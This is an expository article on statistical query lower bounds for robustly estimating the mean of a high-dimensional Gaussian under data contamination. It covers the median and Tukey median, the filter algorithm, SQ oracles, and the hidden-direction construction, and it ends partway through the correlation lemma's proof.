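# Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning a High-Dimensional Gaussian

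## The problem: estimating a Gaussian when some of the data are corrupted

Robust statistics deals with data of which a small part is wrong. Its standard test problem is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian (normal) distribution from samples after someone has tampered with a small fraction ε of them. In one dimension, the median has solved this for more than half a century. In many dimensions, there are slow methods with error proportional to ε and fast methods with error larger by a factor of about √log(1/ε). *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) proves that statistical query algorithms, a broad class that accesses the data only through approximate averages, cannot remove this factor efficiently. The theorem's meaning depends on how the tampering works and what counts as error, so both need exact definitions.

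### Gaussians and the distance between them

The d-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and identity covariance, written N(μ, I), is the distribution of a point whose d coordinates are independent one-dimensional Gaussians, each with variance 1. Coordinate i has mean μᵢ, and the vector μ is the only unknown. The density at a point x is proportional to exp(−‖x − μ‖²/2), so the distribution is symmetric under rotation about μ. Its projection onto any unit vector v is a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 and mean v·μ. Most arguments about this problem, for and against fast algorithms, use these one-dimensional projections.

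With clean data, the average of n samples lies within about √(d/n) of μ, and no other estimator improves on that by more than a constant factor. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about d/ε² samples.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, which equals half the integral of the absolute difference of their densities. *Lecture 2* (2025), from a University of Washington course on robust learning, gives another description that fits tampering well. If X follows one distribution and Y follows the other, the distance is the smallest probability that X and Y differ, over all ways of drawing them jointly. Two distributions at distance 0.01 can therefore produce samples that agree 99 times out of 100.

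The total variation distance between two Gaussians with identity covariance and nearby means is about ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖/√(2π), or 0.4 times the distance between the means, in any dimension. So estimating the mean to within order ε is equivalent to estimating the whole distribution to within order ε in total variation.

### What the adversary may do

Peter Huber proposed the oldest model of corruption in 1964. In Huber contamination, the data come from the mixture (1−ε)·N(μ, I) + ε·N, where N(μ, I) is the Gaussian to be estimated and N is any distribution an adversary chooses. The adversary can add bad points but cannot change or remove good ones.

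Under total-variation contamination, the data come from any distribution within total variation distance ε of N(μ, I). The adversary may therefore remove mass as well as add it, for instance by cutting off the far end of the Gaussian in some direction and putting that mass somewhere else. Every Huber contamination is also a total-variation contamination, as Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) point out in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, because mixing in a share ε of any distribution changes the probability of an event by at most ε. The converse is false. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart stated the problem of robustly learning a Gaussian under total-variation contamination.

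In both models the adversary fixes the corrupted distribution before anyone draws a sample. A more powerful adversary inspects the n samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. We can generate n draws from a distribution at total-variation distance ε from the Gaussian by drawing n Gaussian samples and changing about εn of them. The probability of changing more than (1+c)εn shrinks exponentially in c²εn. An algorithm that withstands the more powerful adversary therefore also handles total-variation contamination, up to a negligible change in ε, and a proof that total-variation contamination is hard also applies to that adversary. The University of Washington notes treat this adversary and total-variation contamination as equivalent for nearly all results in the field.

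The term "strong contamination" is used for two different adversaries, only one of whom may delete clean samples. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use it for an adversary who inspects the samples and replaces some of them, as do Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, use it for an adversary who inspects (1−ε)n clean samples and then adds εn points, deleting none. Their algorithm reaches error O(ε) in polynomial time against that adversary. Confusing the two meanings makes this result appear to refute the lower bound, which concerns a different adversary.

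In every model ε must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the adversary can turn the data into an even mixture of two Gaussians, and there is no way to tell from the data which one is real. The interesting case here is small ε.

### Why error of order ε is the best possible

The sample mean fails because moving one of the n points a distance R moves the mean by R/n, and the adversary can make R arbitrarily large. Maximum likelihood fails too, because for this family of Gaussians the maximum likelihood estimate is the sample mean.

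Discarding points that lie very far out does little to fix the average in high dimension. A typical clean sample already lies at a distance of about √d from μ, so a bad point at that distance does not stand out. If the adversary places εn points there, all in the same direction, the average moves by about ε√d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is a shift of 1, a hundred times ε.

In one dimension, the median estimates the mean μ well even when some of the data are corrupted. Total-variation contamination changes the share of the data below any given point by at most ε. For the clean Gaussian, the share below μ + a is about 1/2 + a/√(2π) when a is small. So the median of the corrupted distribution is at most √(2π)·ε, about 2.5ε, from μ. If the adversary can only add points, the bound halves to √(π/2)·ε, as Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in their add-only paper. About 1/ε² samples are enough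 to bring the median of the data that close to μ.

No estimator can achieve error smaller than order ε, even with unlimited data and computing time. Two Gaussians whose means are 2√(2π)·ε apart have total variation distance about 2ε, so their equal mixture lies within ε of each. An adversary can make the data follow this mixture whichever Gaussian is the true one. Any estimate must then be off by at least √(2π)·ε in one of the two cases, which matches the error the median achieves. Diakonikolas and Kane give a similar argument for Huber contamination, choosing two noise distributions that make the two mixtures coincide, so the error is still at least of order ε when the adversary cannot delete samples.

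### Reaching order ε slowly: the Tukey median

Most extensions of the median to d dimensions become less accurate as d grows. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error of order ε in every coordinate, and so a total error of order ε√d in Euclidean distance. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also be off by order ε√d.

The extension that works is the Tukey median, the point with the greatest Tukey depth. A point's Tukey depth is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of a hyperplane through it. A point at the edge of the cloud has depth near zero, since some hyperplane through it has almost all the data on one side.

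Zhu and colleagues give a short proof that its error is O(ε) under total-variation contamination:

1. In the clean Gaussian, every hyperplane through μ cuts the mass in half, so μ has depth 1/2.
2. Contamination changes the mass on either side of a hyperplane by at most ε. In the corrupted distribution μ therefore still has depth at least 1/2 − ε.
3. The Tukey median is at least as deep as μ there, so it too has depth at least 1/2 − ε.
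4. Going back to the clean Gaussian costs another ε, which leaves the Tukey median a clean depth of at least 1/2 − 2ε.
5. A point at a small distance t from μ has clean depth of about 1/2 − t/√(2π). Hence t is at most about 2√(2π)·ε, or 5ε.

With n samples instead of the full distribution, the same proof works if we replace ε with ε plus a constant times √(d/n). About d/ε² samples are therefore enough. Clean data would require about as many for the same accuracy, so corruption increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor.

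Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, had already shown that under Huber contamination the squared error of the Tukey median is of order max(d/n, ε²), and that no estimator improves on this order. For the coordinate-wise median, the order is d·max(1/n, ε²). They also show that the Tukey median keeps its clean-data accuracy with up to about √(nd) outliers, while the coordinate-wise median tolerates only about √n. For a million samples in 10,000 dimensions, those numbers are 100,000 and 1,000, up to constants.

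The Tukey median is hard to compute. The definition of depth involves every direction, and finding the median is NP-hard in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more explicit method with the same O(ε) error. It takes the ordinary median of the data along each of 2^O(d) directions that form a net covering the unit sphere, then solves a large linear program for a vector that agrees with all these medians. This is also impractical in high dimensions, since 2^d already exceeds 10³⁰ when d = 100.

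A similar gap between slow and fast estimators appears under milder corruption. In *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) study an adversary that can only make samples go missing, each with a probability of at most ε that may depend on its value. Because there are no arbitrary outliers, the error can go to zero as the number of samples grows. But the earlier estimator that uses close to the minimum number of samples takes time exponential in d, and they prove a statistical query lower bound for this problem too.

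### The polynomial-time filter of 2016

Until 2016, every known polynomial-time method had an error of order ε√d, which grows with the dimension d. Two groups then improved on this independently. Lai, Rao and Vempala reached ε√log d under Huber contamination. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, achieved an error that does not depend on the dimension, even against the adversary who inspects the samples and replaces some of them.

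Their algorithm, the filter, looks only for bad points that lie in a similar direction, because these shift the average and also increase the variance in that direction. Bad points scattered in random directions roughly cancel and have little effect on the average. Suppose a fraction ε of the points shifts the average by Δ in the direction v. On average these points must lie Δ/ε away from μ along v, so they add at least ε·(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.01 and a shift of 0.2, the bad points lie 20 standard deviations out on average and add at least 4 to a variance that should be 1. The direction of largest variance is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, which can be computed with routine linear algebra.

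The procedure runs as follows.

1. Discard the points that lie farther from the rest than any clean sample plausibly would.
2. Compute the average μ̂ and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
3. Find the unit vector v along which the variance differs most from 1. Call the difference λ.
4. If λ is at most a constant times ε·log(1/ε), stop and return μ̂.
5. Otherwise, look at how far each point lies from μ̂ along v. Find a threshold T beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian allows, namely a share above 8·exp(−T²/2) plus a small correction. (The comparison leaves a slack of 3√(ελ), because μ̂ is itself slightly wrong.) Delete everything beyond the threshold and return to step 2.

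Step 5 needs two guarantees. The first is that a suitable threshold T exists. If the share of points beyond T stayed under the bound for every T, the bad points could add only about ε·log(1/ε) to the variance, too little to account for the λ that got the algorithm past step 4. The second is that the deletion removes more bad points than good ones. Among the clean samples, a share of at most 2·exp(−T²/2) plus a small correction lies beyond T, and the algorithm deletes only when the total share exceeds about four times that. Each round brings the data closer to the clean sample by at least a fixed amount, so the loop ends after about d rounds. The algorithm uses about d/ε² samples. Both counts are up to logarithmic factors.

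### Why the filter stops at ε√log(1/ε)

When the algorithm stops, the excess variance is at most of order ε·log(1/ε). Since an adversary who shifts the mean by Δ adds Δ²/ε to the variance, the remaining shift is at most of order ε√log(1/ε).

A stricter stopping rule would give a smaller error, but the adversary's ability to delete good points prevents this. The most extreme ε fraction of a Gaussian lies about √(2·ln(1/ε)) from the mean and contributes roughly 2ε·ln(1/ε) of the variance. An adversary who deletes these points lowers the variance by that amount and can then add bad points that restore it.

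In one dimension, for example, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 has one per cent of its mass above 2.33. If ε = 0.01, the adversary can move each point x in that region to −x. This leaves every square unchanged, so the average square is still 1 and the variance falls only to 0.997. But the mean moves to −0.053, more than twice as far as the median, which moves to −0.025. If the adversary does this along one direction of a high-dimensional Gaussian, no direction has suspicious variance, and the filter returns an average that is off by 0.053. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the same change moves the mean about four times as far as the median, so the filter's error grows relative to the median's as ε shrinks.

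Diakonikolas and colleagues explain the obstacle in similar terms in the add-only paper. Along a single direction, a point must lie about √log(1/ε) from the bulk before we can be fairly sure it is an outlier, so an adversary can safely place bad points just inside that distance.

There is also reason to think that refining the variance test alone will not help. The filter uses only two facts about the clean data: the covariance is the identity, and the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Many distributions share these properties, and for that larger class no algorithm, however slow, can achieve an error of smaller order than ε√log(1/ε), even in one dimension. An algorithm that does better has to use the exact shape of the Gaussian. In the example above, the corruption changes the third moment about the mean from zero, its value for a Gaussian, to about −0.24. One could therefore test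 third moments, then fourth moments and so on. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart reach error O(ε) by filtering with higher moments, but their algorithm is slower.

Sum-of-squares algorithms, the other main approach to fast robust estimation, reach about the same error as the filter and have not been shown to do better. They look for a data set that agrees with the given one on a 1−ε fraction of the points and whose moments look like those of a Gaussian. They write these requirements as polynomial constraints and solve a relaxed version by semidefinite programming, a standard kind of convex optimisation. Earlier analyses for Gaussians needed d^O(log(1/ε)) samples, which is more than any polynomial. *Polynomial-Time Sum-of-Squares Can Robustly Estimate Mean and Covariance of Gaussians Optimally* (Kothari, Manohar and Zhang, 2021) reduced this to polynomial samples and time, with error Õ(ε). The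 tilde hides powers of log(1/ε), so the result is optimal only up to those factors. Kothari and colleagues believe their logarithmic factors match the filter's, but their proof does not track them.

### The size of the gap, and the open question

The disputed factor, √ln(1/ε), is modest. It is about 2.1 for ε = 0.01 and 3.7 for ε = 10⁻⁶. Someone with a real data set would hardly notice it, because the constants in these theorems are of similar size. The simple proofs above give 2.5ε for the median and 5ε for the Tukey median. The factor matters for the theory because it grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no constant can absorb it, and because it isn't due to a lack of data. About d/ε² samples contain enough information to find the mean to within O(ε), and the open question was whether a fast algorithm could do so.

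For any fixed ε the factor is a constant, so the question matters only if the running time must stay reasonable as ε shrinks and d grows. Both 2016 groups raised as an open problem whether an algorithm can learn a d-dimensional Gaussian to error O(ε) in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, when the data may come from any distribution within total variation distance ε of the Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues took this problem as the starting point of their lower bound.

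## Statistical queries, and how to prove that many are needed

The open question concerns every polynomial-time algorithm, and nobody knows how to rule them all out directly. Researchers usually argue that such a problem is hard by reduction, showing that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a second problem that they believe to be hard. The argument therefore depends on that belief. In *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012) instead restrict how an algorithm may access the data. They prove, without assuming that another problem is hard, that every algorithm under this restriction needs many steps. Diakonikolas and colleagues work in this framework.

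### The oracles STAT and VSTAT

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm gets information about the data distribution D by querying an oracle, without access to individual data points. For each query, the algorithm picks a function h, and the oracle returns an approximation of E_D[h], the average of h over D. The algorithm can choose each function based on earlier answers. In robust estimation, D is the corrupted distribution, since the samples come from it.

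The oracle STAT(τ) accepts any function h with values between −1 and 1 and returns a number within the tolerance τ of E_D[h]. Suppose h(x) is 1 when the first coordinate of x is below 0.3, and 0 otherwise. If D puts 60 per cent of its mass there, STAT(0.01) may return any number from 0.59 to 0.61. An algorithm solves a problem only if it succeeds whichever permitted answers it receives.

Anyone with samples can simulate this oracle by averaging h over N of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average differs from E_D[h] by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−Nτ²/2). Averaging over N = 2·ln(2k/η)/τ² samples per query is therefore enough to answer k queries with a total failure probability of at most η. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the same order, log(k/η)/τ². For a thousand queries at tolerance 0.01 and a one per cent chance of failure, N is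 about 244,000. The tolerance affects N far more than the number of queries, which enters only through its logarithm. If the algorithm fixes all its queries in advance, it can use one batch of N samples for all of them. If later queries depend on earlier answers, the safe choice is to draw fresh samples for each query.

This calculation is too pessimistic for rare events. The frequency of an event of probability p among t samples has standard deviation √(p(1−p)/t), which is much smaller than 1/√t when p is small. Feldman and colleagues therefore define a second oracle, VSTAT(t). It accepts any h with values between 0 and 1 and returns a number within max(1/t, √(p(1−p)/t)) of p = E_D[h]. Bernstein's inequality guarantees this accuracy for an average over t samples, as Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2021) note in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*.

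For an event of probability 10⁻⁴, VSTAT(10⁶) returns the probability to within 10⁻⁵, a relative error of ten per cent. STAT(10⁻³) corresponds to the same million samples but may return 0. The filter relies on estimates of such small probabilities when it counts the points beyond a threshold. Still, VSTAT(t) is at least as strong as STAT(1/√t) and at most as strong as STAT(1/t). The choice of oracle can therefore change an algorithm's complexity by a power, but cannot make a polynomial complexity exponential.

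A lower bound against VSTAT relies on unhelpful answers, whereas real sampling error is random. Feldman and colleagues show that the bound still applies to algorithms that receive a single true bit, h(x), about each fresh sample x. Suppose such an algorithm uses N samples. For each one, we can query VSTAT(N/η²) for the probability that h(x) = 1, then toss a coin with that bias. Even with the least helpful answers, the tosses follow nearly the same distribution as the true bits, so the algorithm's chance of success falls by at most η.

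### Which algorithms are SQ algorithms

Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries in the 1990s to design algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. In his setting, every data point x has a label, +1 or −1, and noise flips each label independently with some probability q below 1/2. The flips multiply the average of "label times a function of x" by 1 − 2q, so anyone who knows q can divide by this factor to recover the clean average. Every SQ algorithm can therefore be made to tolerate this noise. Kearns also proved that learning parities, a simple class of functions, takes exponentially many queries, so the model also became a tool for proving lower bounds. Feldman and colleagues extended it from labelled examples to any problem whose input is an unknown distribution, including estimating a mean.

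Most methods for working with samples fit the statistical query model, because they use the samples only to compute averages. A spectral method needs the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, whose entries are averages of products xᵢxⱼ, so about d² queries are enough. Moment and tensor methods average products of more coordinates, and need about dᵏ queries for moments of order k. Gradient descent fits because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients at each sample. Expectation maximisation, a standard way to fit mixtures, alternates between giving each point a share in each component and recomputing the components as weighted averages. Feldman and colleagues also list k-means, Markov chain Monte Carlo and simulated annealing as methods that fit the model.

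Queries must be bounded, but a product such as xᵢxⱼ is not. The algorithm can ignore all points beyond a large radius and divide the product by its largest remaining value. With a radius of √(2d·log(1/ε)), the product is at most 2d·log(1/ε), so the rescaled query must have a tolerance finer by that factor, which is only polynomial.

The filter is a less obvious case because it deletes individual points. Diakonikolas and colleagues replace deletion with conditioning on F, the region of points that every round so far has kept. Let 1_F be 1 on F and 0 elsewhere. The average of h over the surviving data is then E_D[h·1_F]/E_D[1_F], a ratio of two queries. Since the filter removes only a fraction of order ε, the denominator is close to 1 and the ratio loses at most a constant factor in accuracy. The search for a threshold T becomes a series of queries about the mass beyond T. In this form the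 filter runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, with a tolerance of about ε divided by a polynomial in d.

So the algorithm with error ε√log(1/ε) is in the class that the lower bound covers. If it were not, we could infer little from the theorem about whether the algorithm can be improved. Feldman and colleagues knew of only one algorithm that provably has no SQ counterpart, Gaussian elimination over a finite field. Reyzin adds variants of hashing and bucketing.

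### Families that every query finds hard to tell apart

To prove that many queries are necessary, we need many candidate distributions with different solutions, such that no single query separates more than a few of them from a common reference. Let D be the reference, D₁ a candidate, and r₁(x) = D₁(x)/D(x) − 1 the relative excess of D₁ over D at x. The average of a query h under D₁ minus its average under D is E_D[r₁·h], so this expectation is all we can learn from h about how D₁ differs from D.

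The pairwise correlation of two candidates compares their excesses directly:

χ_D(D₁, D₂) = E_D[r₁·r₂] = ∫ D₁(x)·D₂(x)/D(x) dx − 1.

The pairwise correlation is positive when D₁ and D₂ tend to exceed D in the same places. If D₁ = D₂, it equals ∫ (D₁ − D)²/D, the chi-squared divergence of D₁ from D. Dividing by D makes this divergence large when D₁ puts much mass where D has very little.

In a small example from Reyzin, D is uniform on the eight three-bit strings, D₁ is uniform on the four whose second bit is 1, and D₂ is uniform on the four whose second and third bits differ. The excess of each distribution is +1 on its own four strings and −1 on the other four. The two excesses have the same sign on four strings and opposite signs on the other four, so their correlation is 0, although each distribution has chi-squared divergence 1 from D. With b bits there are 2ᵇ − 1 such distributions,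 one for each non-empty set of bits whose sum must be odd, and every pair has correlation 0.

A family D₁, …, D_s is (γ, β)-correlated relative to D if |χ_D(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)| is at most γ when i ≠ j and at most β when i = j. The family of bit strings is (0, 1)-correlated. Continuous families seldom reach γ = 0, but a very small γ is enough.

The last definition connects such families to search problems. A search problem consists of a set of possible distributions and, for each of them, the solutions that count as correct. In robust mean estimation, the distributions are the corrupted Gaussians, and a solution is an estimate of the mean, which is correct if it lies within the required error of the true mean. For given γ and β, the statistical dimension of the problem is the largest number s for which there are a reference D and a finite family such that, for every possible solution, the members for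 which it is wrong form a (γ, β)-correlated family of size at least s.

If no solution is correct for two members of the family, each solution is wrong for all but at most one, so s is at least the size of the family minus 1. In the Gaussian problem, D is the standard Gaussian, and each member differs from it only along one hidden direction.

### The query lower bound and its proof

Suppose a problem has statistical dimension s for given γ and β. Feldman and colleagues prove that, for every γ′ > 0, an SQ algorithm needs at least

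s·γ′/(β − γ)

queries to STAT(√(γ + γ′)) to solve it. The same number holds for VSTAT(1/(3(γ + γ′))).

The proof is short. Take an algorithm without randomness, and let τ = √(γ + γ′).

1. Run the algorithm and answer each query h with exactly E_D[h], as if the data came from the reference distribution. The algorithm eventually returns some solution f.
2. By the definition of s, the solution f is wrong for at least s members of the family. Let Dᵢ be one of them. If every answer had been within τ of the corresponding average under Dᵢ, then all the answers would have been permitted for Dᵢ as well, and the algorithm would return the wrong f when the data really come from Dᵢ. So for at least one query the two averages differ by more than τ. We say that this query rules out Dᵢ.
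3. Suppose that a single query h rules out a members. For each of them |E_D[rᵢ·h]| is greater than τ. Choose signs that make all these numbers positive and add them up. The sum, E_D[h·(±r₁ ± … ± r_a)], is greater than aτ.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most E_D[h²] times E_D[(±r₁ ± … ± r_a)²]. The first factor is at most 1, because h lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying out the second gives a terms of size at most β and a(a − 1) terms of size at most γ. Hence a²τ² < aβ + a(a − 1)γ.
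5. Dividing by a and rearranging gives a < (β − γ)/(τ² − γ), which is (β − γ)/γ′.
6. The queries together must rule out at least s members, and each rules out fewer than (β − γ)/γ′. So there are at least s·γ′/(β − γ) queries.

We can picture the excesses rᵢ as arrows in a high-dimensional space, with the correlation as the inner product. In the simplest case, γ = 0 and β = 1, the arrows are perpendicular and have length at most 1. A query is also an arrow of length at most 1, and it rules out Dᵢ only if its inner product with rᵢ exceeds τ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the inner product can exceed τ for at most 1/τ² of the perpendicular arrows. At tolerance 0.01, any query therefore rules out at most 10,000 members of the family, however large the family is.

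When γ is positive, the arrows may share a common component, and one query along that component could rule out the whole family. The theorem therefore uses a tolerance above √γ, because step 5 gives no limit on a when the tolerance is √γ or less.

The proof for VSTAT must also account for the query's average p, which is small when the query is about a rare event. Because the query's values lie between 0 and 1, E_D[h²] is at most p, so a small p makes the arrow short. But VSTAT also answers such queries more accurately, with a squared error proportional to p, so p cancels from the two sides of step 4.

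If each solution is correct for only a tiny share of the family, a randomized algorithm that succeeds with probability 2/3 still needs about two thirds of the stated number of queries. The easier task of deciding whether the data come from D or from some member of the family, without identifying the member, still needs about a third of the stated number at the same success probability.

The core of the argument comes from earlier work. Blum and colleagues defined a dimension of this kind for labelled data in 1994, and Szörényi later found the short Cauchy–Schwarz proof that Reyzin reproduces. Feldman and colleagues adapted the argument to arbitrary distributions. Their main theorem uses the average correlation within large subfamilies, a refinement they needed for planted cliques. Diakonikolas and colleagues need only the pairwise version above.

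### A case with numbers

Take a family with s = 10³⁰, β = 1 and γ = 10⁻⁸. The number γ′ is free, and each choice gives a different statement about the same problem:

| γ′ | Tolerance τ | Members one query can rule out, at most | Queries needed, at least | 1/τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 10⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁸ | 10²² | 5 × 10⁷ |
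| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10⁸ |

The third row, with γ′ = γ, is the usual choice. It gives nearly the finest tolerance the theorem covers and only slightly lowers the number of queries required. Making 10²² queries at a billion a second would take about 300,000 years.

The last column shows roughly how many samples it takes to simulate one answer. It levels off near 10⁸ = 1/γ, because the theorem only covers tolerances of at least √γ. An algorithm can avoid the bound by asking for more accurate answers, but each answer then takes about 10⁸ samples and at least as many steps to read them. That is feasible in this example. To prove that no polynomial-time SQ algorithm exists, we need both the number of queries and 1/γ to grow faster than any polynomial. This requires a huge family whose members are extremely close to uncorrelated.

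### What the bound limits

The bound is unconditional within the model. It would hold even if someone found fast algorithms for problems that now seem hard, because it counts only queries and allows unlimited computation between them. The queries may even be functions that no fast algorithm can evaluate. Brennan and colleagues give an extreme example, the planted clique problem, where the task is to detect a group of k mutually connected vertices planted in a random graph on N vertices. If the whole graph counts as one sample, the single query "does the graph contain a clique of size k?" solves the problem for any k well above log N, whereas every polynomial-time algorithm known in 2021 needed k to be of order √N. The number of queries can therefore be far smaller than the running time. A lower bound on queries is still a lower bound on running time for algorithms in the model, since each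 query takes at least one step. The important restriction is that each query is a function of one sample, so a method that compares samples in pairs may fall outside the model.

Diakonikolas and colleagues stress that their bounds concern running time. Multiplying 10²² queries by 5 × 10⁷ samples for each does not give the amount of data needed. An algorithm that fixed all 10²² queries in advance could answer them from one batch of about 5.6 × 10⁹ samples with a one per cent chance of failure, because the sample size N grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

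Each learning problem in their paper has an SQ algorithm that needs close to the minimum number of samples but takes exponential time. For robust mean estimation, one such algorithm takes medians along 2^O(d) directions. It finds the median along a direction v by querying the mass on one side of a threshold, at tolerance ε/2, and adjusting the threshold until the answer is close to one half. The inexact answers add only O(ε) to the error of each median. If we fix a grid of thresholds in advance, the logarithm of the number of queries is of order d, up to a small term for the grid. A single batch of about d/ε² samples is then enough to answer all the queries, which is about as many as the Tukey median needs. Each query is coarse and easy to simulate, so the algorithm is impractical only because the number of queries is exponential in d.

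## Hiding a one-dimensional distribution in an unknown direction

The query lower bound requires a family of nearly uncorrelated distributions. Diakonikolas and colleagues build this family from a single distribution A on the real line. Each member follows A along one direction of d-dimensional space and is Gaussian in the orthogonal directions, and only the chosen direction differs between members. The correlation between two members therefore depends only on A and the angle between their directions, which reduces the d-dimensional problem to a calculation with A.

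### The distribution P_v and the problem of finding v

For a unit vector v, let P_v be the distribution of a point whose coordinate along v follows A and whose coordinates in the perpendicular directions are independent standard Gaussians. To draw from P_v, take a point from N(0, I), subtract its component along v, and add ξv, where ξ is a draw from A. The density is

P_v(x) = A(v·x) · exp(−‖x − (v·x)v‖²/2) / (2π)^((d−1)/2).

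Let G be the density of N(0, 1). The density of N(0, I) is the same product with G(v·x) in place of A(v·x), so the ratio of P_v to N(0, I) at x is A(v·x)/G(v·x), which depends on x only through v·x.

For example, A could be an equal mixture of two narrow Gaussians with variance 0.1 and means ±√0.9, about ±0.95. A then has mean 0 and variance 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The data fall into two groups along v, with very few points between them, and are standard Gaussian along every perpendicular direction. The chi-squared divergence of A from N(0, 1) is about 0.84.

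Non-Gaussian component analysis is the problem of finding v from data, or of deciding whether the data come from some P_v or from N(0, I). Blanchard and colleagues introduced it in signal processing in 2006. With unlimited computing time, about d samples are enough to solve it under mild assumptions on A. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes the brute-force method, which covers the sphere with 2^O(d) directions, projects the data onto each, and tests every projection for a departure from N(0, 1).

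No method can succeed with far fewer samples. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) gives a bound that assumes only that A has mean zero. For the two-group example in 10,000 dimensions, the bound implies that any test using 1,400 samples has false-positive and false-negative probabilities that sum to at least 0.2.

### Why low moments and random projections do not reveal v

If A has a nonzero mean η, the mean of P_v is ηv, which reveals the direction. If the mean is 0 but the variance is 1 + η, the covariance matrix is I + ηvvᵀ, and v is the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is not 1. If the mean and variance match those of N(0, 1) but the third moment is κ instead of 0, the average of xᵢxⱼxₖ is κvᵢvⱼvₖ, which also reveals v. To hide v, A must therefore match the moments of N(0, 1) up to some order m. Estimating the moments of order k takes about dᵏ queries, so a larger m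 makes v harder to find.

If the first m moments of A match those of N(0, 1), then all moments of P_v up to order m equal those of N(0, I), for every direction v. In the two-group example, the first three moments match, but the fourth is 1.38 instead of 3. In 10,000 dimensions there are 10¹⁶ ordered products of four coordinates, and the average of a typical one differs from its Gaussian value by about 10⁻⁸.

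Diakonikolas (2018), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Statistical Estimation Problems*, a talk at MIT, describes a second natural approach, which is to pick a direction v′ at random and check whether the data look Gaussian along it. This fails because a random v′ is nearly perpendicular to v. The overlap v·v′ has standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d = 10,000. At that overlap, the projection of P_v in the two-group example has a chi-squared divergence of only about 10⁻¹⁷ from N(0, 1). An overlap of 0.1 is ten standard deviations from zero and occurs about once in 10²³ random directions.

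An SQ algorithm may use any bounded function as a query, so ruling out these two approaches is not enough to prove a lower bound. The correlation lemma applies to all such queries.

### The correlation lemma

Suppose that A matches the first m moments of N(0, 1). Then for all unit vectors v and v′, the pairwise correlation of P_v and P_v′ relative to N(0, I) has absolute value at most

|v·v′|^(m+1) · χ²(A, N(0, 1)).

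We can assume that χ²(A, N(0, 1)) is finite, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. Let X be a draw from N(0, I), and let Y = v·X and Z = v′·X. Both are standard Gaussians, and their correlation is v·v′ = cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and v′. The relative excess of P_v over N(0, I) at X is r(Y), where r = A/G − 1, and that of P_v′ is r(Z). The pairwise correlation is therefore E[r(Y)·r(Z)], which does not depend on d.

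The proof writes r as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which suit the Gaussian much as sines and cosines suit a periodic function. The first five are 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and x⁴ − 6x² + 3. A single formula defines them all:

exp(ux − u²/2) = He₀(x) + He₁(x)·u + He₂(x)·u²/2! + He₃(x)·u³/3! + …

Let Hᵢ be Heᵢ divided by √(i!).

1. Under the standard Gaussian, the Hᵢ are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. To see this, multiply exp(uX − u²/2) by exp(wX − w²/2) and take the average over a standard Gaussian X. The result is exp(uw), which contains only terms with equal powers of u and w. Comparing coefficients shows that E[Heᵢ(X)·Heⱼ(X)] is i! if i = j and 0 otherwise.

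2. Since χ²(A, N(0, 1)) is finite, A/G has a finite mean square under the Gaussian. Every such function is a sum of multiples of the Hᵢ, so A/G = a₀H₀ + a₁H₁ + a₂H₂ + … By step 1, aᵢ is the Gaussian average of (A/G)·Hᵢ, which is the average of Hᵢ under A.

3. The average of Hᵢ under A depends only on the first i moments of A, because Hᵢ is a polynomial of degree i. For i from 1 to m these moments are Gaussian, so aᵢ equals the Gaussian average of Hᵢ, which is 0. Also a₀ = 1. Hence r contains only terms with i ≥ m + 1, and its mean square, χ²(A, N(0, 1)), is the sum of their aᵢ².

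4. Rotating by θ multiplies the i-th term by cosⁱθ. We can write Z = Y·cos θ + Q·sin θ, where Q is a standard Gaussian independent of Y. Fix Y = y and average exp(uZ − u²/2) over Q. This gives exp(uy·cos θ + u²·sin²θ/2 − u²/2), which simplifies to exp((u·cos θ)y − (u·cos θ)²/2). That is the defining formula with u·cos θ in place of u. Comparing coefficients, the average of Hᵢ(Z) given Y = y is cosⁱθ·Hᵢ(y).

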